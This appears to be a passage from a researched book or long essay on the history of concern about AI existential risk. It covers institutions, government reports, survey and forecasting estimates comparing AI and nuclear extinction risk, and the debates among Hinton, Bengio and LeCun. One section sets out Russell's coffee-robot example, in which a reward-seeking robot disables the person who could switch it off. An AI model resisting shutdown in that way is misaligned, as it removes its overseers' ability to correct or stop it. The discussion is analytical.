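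Some of the agreement again depended on wording. Someone who thought the chance of an existential catastrophe was practically zero could accept efforts in proportion to its "expected impact", because that would mean hardly any effort. Agreement on the self-improvement principle is harder to explain this way, but the principle doesn't define "strict" or make anyone responsible for checking compliance. Under another principle, also voluntary, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but Bostrom's model of a race suggests that such a promise may not last.

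In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution that had no legal force. The Future of Life Institute had written in 2015, in *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites*, that the movement did not aim to slow AI research. But in 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

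### The centres at Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from the technology writer James Martin. Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from CRASSH at Cambridge, acknowledged that Tallinn also paid for much of the early work, including the Puerto Rico conference. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, awarded £10 million for another Cambridge centre, on the future of intelligence, which Hawking helped to open in October 2016.

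Private donors therefore supplied most of the money that made the subject academically respectable, and a few of them had great influence. Without Musk and Tallinn, there might have been no Puerto Rico conference or grants programme. The growth of the field partly reflects what a few rich people were worried about, although this doesn't make the research wrong.

The centres and their allies treated AI and nuclear weapons as compatible causes. In 2015 Tegmark lectured on how automation affects the risk of accidental nuclear war, and late that year, according to Conn, the Future of Life Institute began to put more effort into nuclear issues. It joined a campaign to identify and stigmatise companies that invest in new nuclear weapons.

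The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, had barred it from raising money or hiring staff since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for many years, blamed a clash between the institute's fast, flexible way of working and the faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions. These accounts come from the institute's side, and the university gave few details in public. Neither side said that the institute had closed because its warnings about AI had proved wrong, and by 2024 those warnings were much more widely accepted than when it opened.

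### What governments did

Politicians started to hear these arguments in 2015. That September the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre arranged for Bostrom, Russell and others to speak about AI safety at an event in London that many members of parliament attended. In October Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at a United Nations event.

On 12 October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, a committee of officials accepted that it was prudent to give some attention to harmful superintelligence. But the committee concluded that long-term fears should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not they were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy and to invest in research.

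This argument is sensible for research, since much of what Russell and his co-authors wanted would also make ordinary systems safer. It works less well for anything that takes a long time to arrange, such as an international agreement or an agency with the power to inspect AI companies. A government would have had reason to start on those in 2016 if it expected superintelligence within twenty years, but not if it expected it in two centuries.

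President Barack Obama discussed the same subject in an interview that *Wired* published that day. He was more concerned about specialised AI systems than about general AI, for which he joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. His example of a specialised system was an algorithm whose only job was to get hold of the nuclear codes and launch missiles. He had told his national security staff not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry instead about hostile people breaking into important systems.

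The algorithm Obama described resembles Wiener's war-game machine because in both cases a narrow program causes a nuclear disaster. He worried that AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous, not that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His joke about the power cord depends on people noticing the danger in time and the machine letting them reach the plug. Good and Russell had both questioned these assumptions.

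In Britain the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also published its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, on 12 October. The report concentrated on skills, bias, transparency and legal responsibility, not on superintelligence. The committee thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole field, but wanted a standing commission to examine the social, legal and ethical effects of AI. Instead of setting up that commission, the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017, with a remit mostly about present uses of data and AI.

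Neither country passed a law on advanced AI before 2018. The clearest official results were in research funding. Alongside its report, the White House published a plan that listed long-term safety, including the safety of self-improving systems, as a subject for federal research funding. The US National Science Foundation had also invited proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation official had contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include wording similar to that of the Musk-funded programme.

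## Estimates of extinction risk from AI and from nuclear war

The White House committee of 2016 thought superintelligence deserved some attention but did not estimate how likely a disaster was. Ranking AI against nuclear war by likelihood requires an estimate for each, and few people have published both. The main sources are a conference survey from 2008, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and a forecasting tournament from 2022. Surveys of AI researchers are much larger but do not cover nuclear war.

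### A questionnaire in Oxford

In July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom informally surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). They asked for separate best guesses at the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100.

The median guess for the probability of extinction was 5 per cent from superintelligent AI, 1 per cent from all nuclear wars, and 19 per cent from any cause.

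Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They did not publish the number of replies, and they left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. The respondents had also chosen to travel to Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks, so they were probably more worried than most people.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2014, Vincent Müller and Bostrom published a survey about AI alone. They asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist one day, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The 170 respondents gave an average of 18 per cent to the worst outcome, existential catastrophe. The 29 from a list of the most-cited AI researchers gave it an average of 8 per cent.

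Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run similar surveys since 2016. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent probability to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran a much larger round in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent, took part. The median for the extremely bad outcome was again 5 per cent.

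Like Müller and Bostrom, the researchers told respondents to assume that very capable AI would arrive. They also asked each person one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" that did not include that assumption.

| What the researcher had to estimate | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
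| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet the median estimate was 10 per cent for the first and 5 per cent for the second. Different people answered each question, and many of them probably chose round numbers, so the median could easily jump from 5 to 10. The means are closer together. Still, little can be concluded from a difference between 5 and 10 per cent in these surveys.

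About 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68 per cent still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

### Ord's one in ten and one in a thousand

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. He defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his figures include disasters that leave survivors who never recover.

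These estimates are one philosopher's judgements, though he reached them after researching a book on the subject. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". His ranking holds at that level of precision. If his AI estimate were three times too high and his nuclear estimate three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. If both were wrong by a factor of ten in those directions, the two risks would be equal.

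*Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that the exact size of the estimates matters a good deal to Ord's case, because he claims that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk, and a merely worrying risk would not be enough to support that claim.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their figures.

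The organisers defined the outcomes more precisely than anyone had before. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humans, about 800 million people at the time, within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction after it happens, so for questions about the years after 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast. This gives forecasters a reason to take the task seriously, but the group whose forecasts they are predicting may be wrong.

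The forecasters with the best scores gave lower estimates of extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautioned against reading too much into this. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasts with each other a lot.

### The ratios for extinction

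| Source and outcome | AI | Nuclear war | AI risk divided by nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |

In all four rows, the estimated probability of extinction is higher for AI than for nuclear war. In three of them it is about five times as high, although the probabilities themselves differ widely. Guests at the 2008 conference gave both dangers about 13 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

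One explanation comes from the tournament, where participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some people are more inclined than others to expect disaster, and dividing one of a person's estimates by another removes much of that difference. Comparing one person's estimate for AI with someone else's for nuclear war is therefore a mistake. The row for the tournament's experts has this weakness, because its AI figure came from 29 AI experts and its nuclear figure from 13 nuclear experts.

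Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at five times. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agreed on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks and differed only on their absolute size, which is wrong for AI and nuclear war. A government could spend its money very differently depending on which of the two ratios it used.

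In March 2026, the combined forecast of users of the website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). These figures give only a lower limit for the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk. Even if nuclear war accounted for all of the other 2 points, AI would be about one and a half times as likely a cause.

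The ranking of the two risks also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters thought nuclear war ten times as likely a cause as AI, at 0.001 per cent against 0.0001 per cent. They thought AI three times as likely a cause as nuclear war by 2050, and five times as likely by 2100. They were comparing existing weapons with machines that might exist later. The view that AI is the greater danger "this century" is compatible with the view that nuclear weapons are the greater danger now, which is close to what Hawking wrote in his last book.

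### Why the order reverses for a global catastrophe

The superforecasters did rate nuclear war as more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe. The 2008 conference participants also rated nuclear war as more likely than AI to kill a billion people.

| Source and outcome | AI | Nuclear war | AI risk divided by nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, at least a billion dead by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
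| Tournament superforecasters, over 10% of humans dead by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.53 |
| Tournament experts, over 10% of humans dead by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |

The two tables are consistent, because a catastrophe may leave survivors. The superforecasters' figures imply that the chance of a catastrophe becoming extinction is 0.074 / 4, or about 1 in 54, for nuclear war and 0.38 / 2.13, or about 1 in 6, for AI. These ratios are approximate, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but about a tenth as likely to end in extinction if it happened. The contrast was starker in 2008, when the median guess for AI was 5 per cent both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Taken literally, this implies that an AI that killed a billion people would certainly kill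 everyone.

The forecasters expected some people to survive a nuclear war because most of the targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody is likely to aim a warhead at the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Killing even a tenth of humanity would take either a very large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter.

Some participants made the same point about AI, arguing that a machine would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt down people in remote places. Others answered that it might use up resources people need or make the environment uninhabitable. A war ends when the weapons are gone or the governments stop fighting, but a machine could keep doing such damage for as long as it pursued its goal.

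The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 per cent, while its nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear one at 8 per cent, so the experts did not share the reversal. People who choose to study a danger may well fear it more than others do, but 45 experts from other fields also gave a median of 8 per cent for a nuclear catastrophe.

### The panel of 2026

The newest large survey covers the risk from AI but not from nuclear war. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

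The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was put at 15 per cent. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 per cent in the slow one. The institute did not publish a separate figure for nuclear war, which is part of the remaining risk along with pandemics and all other causes.

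In the rapid scenario, AI also ranks above nuclear war as a cause of global catastrophe, and the reversal disappears. In the slow scenario, nuclear war could still rank first. The slow scenario already looks doubtful in late 2026, because the best models can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person several working days. But the rapid scenario also includes physical work, where machines have made less progress.

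An earlier round of the same panel, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. They were a broader group than the AI experts of 2022, who numbered about 30.

Other recent figures look far more alarming because "catastrophic" has no fixed meaning. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, thresholds that many past wars and recessions would meet.

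### Reasons to distrust the numbers

The samples are often small and usually self-selected. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The organisers reported, as quoted in the same discussion, that about 42 per cent of the experts but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously.

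*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a more extreme result from the audience at a Harvard event. Before the speakers began, audience members answered a question very similar to one of Grace's. Their median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times that of the AI researchers.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events, stated as odds, gave much lower figures. A person who thinks extinction "possible but very unlikely" may write 1 per cent on a form that asks for percentages, but one in a million on a form whose examples include lightning strikes. One of the institute's employees expected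 a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly thought about these questions before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect, however, could still change estimates by a factor of a hundred.

Estimates of nuclear risk have the same problem. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The specialists' median was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. Yet the superforecasters of 2022 had given a 1.83 per cent chance to a nuclear disaster that killed about 80 times as many people by 2050. The larger disaster should be less likely, and the five extra years are too few to explain the difference.

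In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their estimates ranged from 0.000000005 per cent to 0.02 per cent, a four-million-fold difference.

History is little help in estimating the risk of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, because no such war has happened. Some tournament forecasters used the "rule of three", under which an event that has not occurred in n years very likely has an annual probability below 3/n. After 77 years, that gives a ceiling of 3.9 per cent a year. But a risk of 3.9 per cent every year from 2022 would add up to about a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100, so the record is compatible with almost any forecast for the century. Forecasters have no such record for superintelligence.

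Older forecasts are hard to score for a similar reason. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists in security and non-proliferation for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median answer was 20 per cent. No attack occurred, but there was an 80 per cent chance of that even if their estimate was right, so the result doesn't show whether the true risk was 20 per cent or tiny.

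Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped to run such a tournament. In the peer-reviewed account of it, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that four months of discussion did little to change the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters.

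Averaging may also fail to resolve disagreement about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, with experts who consider it effectively zero. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, experts tend to fall into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. A median between the camps may reflect the opinion of very few people.

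The same 2025 survey found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. This could mean that the low estimates come from people who have not studied the arguments, or equally that people who find the arguments unconvincing stop reading about them.

### What the forecasters got wrong

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The clearest failure in its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concerned AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four such measures of progress, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

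The institute found that participants with accurate short-term forecasts did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress therefore do not show that their estimates of AI risk are also too low, since a forecaster could misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it will be harmless.

The superforecasters' estimates depended on how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive. In a follow-up survey, those who replied put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent. This rose to 1 per cent when the organisers told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. That is about 14 times the tournament's 0.074 per cent for nuclear war, rather than the 5 times found in the tournament itself. The comparison is rough, since the follow-up defined extinction less strictly.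 Still, for anyone who thinks such AI very likely by 2070, the 1 per cent estimate is more relevant than the lower one, which does not assume that such AI will arrive by then.

The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom will declare by 2030 that human-level AI exists, and the experts gave it 9 per cent.

### Why people use the numbers anyway

A risk remains uncertain when experts describe it without a figure, and readers can misjudge how likely the experts think it is. Williams and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean that the odds were favourable. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Musk gave no figure when he wrote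 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", so his readers could not tell how large a chance he had in mind.

A government that spends nothing on a danger has also estimated that the risk is too small to justify the cost. Writing the estimate down as a number at least lets others challenge it.

Estimates that differ widely can still lead to the same decision. Williams and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters about a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The specialists put the chance of a nuclear disaster at 5%. They thought the network would reduce that risk by a quarter, and that $500 million would raise the chance that it gets built from 15% to 25%. The money would therefore cut the chance of disaster by 0.125 percentage points (5% × 25% × 10%). Since a disaster would kill at least 10 million people, this would save 12,500 lives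 on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about the network and less worried about war, and their figures give 1,200 lives at about $420,000 each. US regulators commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million, so the network looks like good value on either set of estimates.

The same calculation for AI would require a similar estimate of how much a given measure would help. The tournament's participants had to judge this informally when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various dangers. Both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk than to AI only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing protection. They thought nuclear war was the likelier catastrophe, but apparently also thought that AI was receiving too little money.

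### Whether the nuclear figures are too low

Published estimates of the chance that nuclear war causes extinction or something comparable within about a century run from 0.005 per cent to nearly 1.6 per cent, a more than 300-fold difference. Much of this difference comes from disagreement about nuclear winter. The tournament's nuclear experts thought a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction more than seven times as likely. The institute suggested that the two groups disagreed more about the effects of the resulting smoke than about whether war would happen.

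Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter. Others doubted that even a global war would cause one. They suspected that researchers who had campaigned for arms control had chosen frightening assumptions. One team admitted that it was hard to tell whether such researchers' results had led them to campaign or their campaigning had influenced their results.

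The tournament's definition of extinction also leaves out an outcome that Bostrom and Ord both count as existential. If 50 million people survived a nuclear war but their descendants never rebuilt an advanced civilisation, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074 per cent would not include it. Ord's estimate does include it, and is still only 0.1 per cent. A person who thinks recovery doubtful could reasonably go much higher, but matching Ord's figure for AI would require a 10 per cent chance that nuclear war causes permanent ruin this century. Even the nuclear experts gave only an 8 per cent chance to a war that killed a tenth of humanity, so on their figures the risk would be below 10 per cent even if humanity could never recover from such a war.

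Future arsenals are another reason for caution, because a finding that today's weapons could not kill everyone may not hold for the weapons of 2080. The median superforecaster expected 13,500 warheads in 2040 and eleven nuclear-armed countries by 2050, two more than now. These increases are modest, but the world has had five times as many warheads before.

### AI as a cause of nuclear war

The dangers from AI and nuclear war overlap because AI could cause a nuclear war, though the tables list them separately. Several of the tournament's teams listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill large numbers of people.

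AI could contribute to a nuclear war without being hostile. Leaders of a nuclear state feel safe partly because some of its missiles would survive a surprise attack, usually those on submarines that nobody can find. If AI could analyze enough sensor data to find them, those leaders might launch early in a crisis rather than risk losing the weapons. Automated warning systems could also leave leaders less time to question a false alarm the way Petrov did in 1983. And if one country seemed about to gain the decisive advantage that Bostrom described, a rival might attack to prevent it. Some American and British intellectuals recommended much the same thing when only the United States had the bomb.

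Specialists differ in how seriously they take these possibilities. In the 2024 study, participants who were more worried about nuclear war often mentioned new military technologies. But when Williams and colleagues asked about missile submarines becoming easier to detect, the median participant did not change their forecast, whereas a war between Russia and NATO would have tripled it. AI might also make nuclear war less likely, for example by recognising a false alarm that a tired officer would miss.

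The experts of 2026 disagreed about how to count such cases. Some argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others regarded nuclear war and pandemics as large dangers whatever happened with AI. The same difficulty arises with Wiener's 1960 example of a war-game machine.

Whether a nuclear war caused mainly by AI counts as a nuclear or an AI catastrophe can change which risk ranks higher. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13 per cent. If they counted every nuclear war as a nuclear catastrophe, and AI would be the main cause of a quarter of them, reclassifying that quarter would lower the nuclear figure to 3 per cent and raise the AI figure to 3.13 per cent. The extinction estimates would hardly change, because a quarter of the nuclear extinction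 risk is less than 0.02 percentage points.

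## How the views of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun developed

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have argued in public about the dangers of AI for years, and two of them have changed their minds. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, and were well placed to judge the early warnings. By October 2026, LeCun was the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned, according to Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

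### A conversation at the Royal Society

In 2015 Bostrom spoke to a hall full of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. A man in the audience objected that people can't control even basic computer worms, so they would have to work with advanced AI, or for it, and not necessarily contain it. Bostrom replied, with some frustration, that the man was among those who thought the control problem hopeless.

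Hinton, who worked for Google and gave the keynote speech, told Bostrom afterwards that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He expected AI "no sooner than 2070". Khatchadourian, who overheard the conversation, reported that Hinton was pessimistic because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

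Khatchadourian compared this to a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works. The parallel concerns scientists' motives, not the size of the danger. Joy's proposal that researchers give up the most dangerous technologies looks less workable if a leading researcher could expect his work to be misused and still carry on.

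Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

That track record is weak statistical evidence. There is no case in nature where the less intelligent party designed the more intelligent one and could choose its goals. Voters and shareholders also control people more intelligent than themselves, but the gap is small and the law supports their control. The example of the baby is more useful because it suggests that the weaker party can be safe if the stronger one cares about it. Mothers evolved to care about their babies, but nobody knows how to reliably build that concern into a machine.

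Hinton had therefore accepted a central premise of Bostrom's argument by 2015. He did not treat it as urgent, presumably because he thought the machine was at least 55 years away.

### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce this drive "any more than horns do". Like Pinker, they traced the human drives to survive and dominate to evolution, and concluded that a machine will have them only if somebody builds them in.

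When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied with the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. He described the example as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses a series of actions, each leading to new situations with known probabilities. In the example, a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button.

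Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person switches the robot off on the way. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it ignores the person and 1 if it presses the button first. It will therefore press the button even though it has no hatred, ambition or built-in wish to survive, which is the simplest form of instrumental convergence.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". In the example, a penalty of 0.02 for harming a person is enough, because pressing the button is then worth only 0.98. But if the robot can lock the kitchen door instead, it harms nobody, incurs no penalty and gets the full reward of 1. The designers can add a penalty for locking doors once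 they think of it. Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Russell is about whether designers would think of enough of these penalties, or notice missing ones in time.

LeCun had several other replies:

- After the robot delivers the coffee, it has no more reason to stay switched on. (Bostrom's paperclip machine, which could never be quite sure it had finished, was meant to answer this.)
- People can correct a machine's objective when it misbehaves, much as they use education and laws on each other. This should be easier with machines, because engineers can change the objective directly.
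- Any machine is physically vulnerable. A virus has no intelligence and can still kill a person.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The last reply is the least convincing. A specialised program wins at chess because chess has fixed rules, but a contest against a machine that chooses its own methods does not. The defending machine would also need suitable goals, and it would presumably have weapons. Bengio, who took part in the discussion, thought this was what Russell meant when he called the idea "terrifying".

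LeCun also cited orangutans, which are intelligent but do not try to dominate each other. They are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a wish for power, but Russell had not denied this, and the robot in his example has no such wish either.

In one exchange, LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this supported his argument, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable that bad side effects had appeared and the company had corrected them. They agreed on the facts but drew opposite conclusions, because LeCun assumed that people would be able to correct the next mistake too. Bengio observed that mistakes had always done limited, local harm when agents were weak, but that more powerful agents would make mistakes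 more harmful and leave people less time to react.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take such a risk. The figure was Bengio's guess at their attitude, and neither LeCun nor Zador had offered it as an estimate. The remaining chance of one in a thousand is the same as Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, so someone satisfied with those odds could still have as much reason to worry about AI as Ord had to worry about nuclear weapons.

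### What ChatGPT changed for Bengio

Bengio took a middle position in 2019, writing in the same discussion that machines of this kind were not coming tomorrow, but that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". He was more critical of himself in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. There he recalled reading a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* and understanding the argument intellectually, without feeling that it had anything to do with his own career. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He had also thought it would probably be so unlike current methods that nobody could design safety measures for it yet, a view Andrew Ng had shared.

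When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and they could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was even better at the deliberate reasoning he had thought was missing. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had improved it mainly by using more computing power and more or better data, without finding any new principle.

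Bengio had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply the missing reasoning ability. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away (2028 to 2043). A researcher's hopes for his own method are weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive, but the rest of Bengio's argument did not depend on them. He reasoned that if more computing power had already achieved so much, nobody could safely assume that the next step required decades of new ideas.

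He had other reasons for alarm besides the date. Someone with modest skill and little data could cheaply turn a harmless model to malicious use. People were already connecting chatbots to the internet as agents that pursued goals. He began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to control such an agent. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb".

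Bengio's essay also used the story of Szilard and Fermi, but for a different purpose from Russell's. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the 10 per cent chance of a chain reaction. Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio wanted AI researchers to follow Fermi when making scientific claims and Szilard when making decisions.

### Hinton's argument from hardware

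Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began to warn publicly about AI. Bengio credited him with an argument from a talk in Cambridge that month. It held that discovering the principles of human intelligence would be enough to build superhuman machines, because digital computers calculate exactly and can pass on what they have learned far faster than people can.

Speech carries about 39 bits a second. A network with a trillion connection strengths, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. Conveying them at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years, whereas a link that carries 100 billion bits a second would transfer them in under three minutes. Developers can therefore train many copies of a network on different material at the same time and combine the results. People can't do this because no one can copy the connections of one brain into another.

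This is a good argument that machines as capable as people would become more capable than people. It does not depend on Good's intelligence explosion, so Thorstad's objections to accelerating growth mostly do not apply to it. It also leaves open what the machines would do with their knowledge. Computers could copy files just as well in 2015, when Hinton was talking about 2070. The new evidence in 2023 was that networks of this kind could learn language and some reasoning, which made their advantages in copying matter.

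### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It said that the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, "alongside" other threats to whole societies, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Hinton and Bengio led the list of signatories, according to the AI newsletter Obsolete, but LeCun did not sign.

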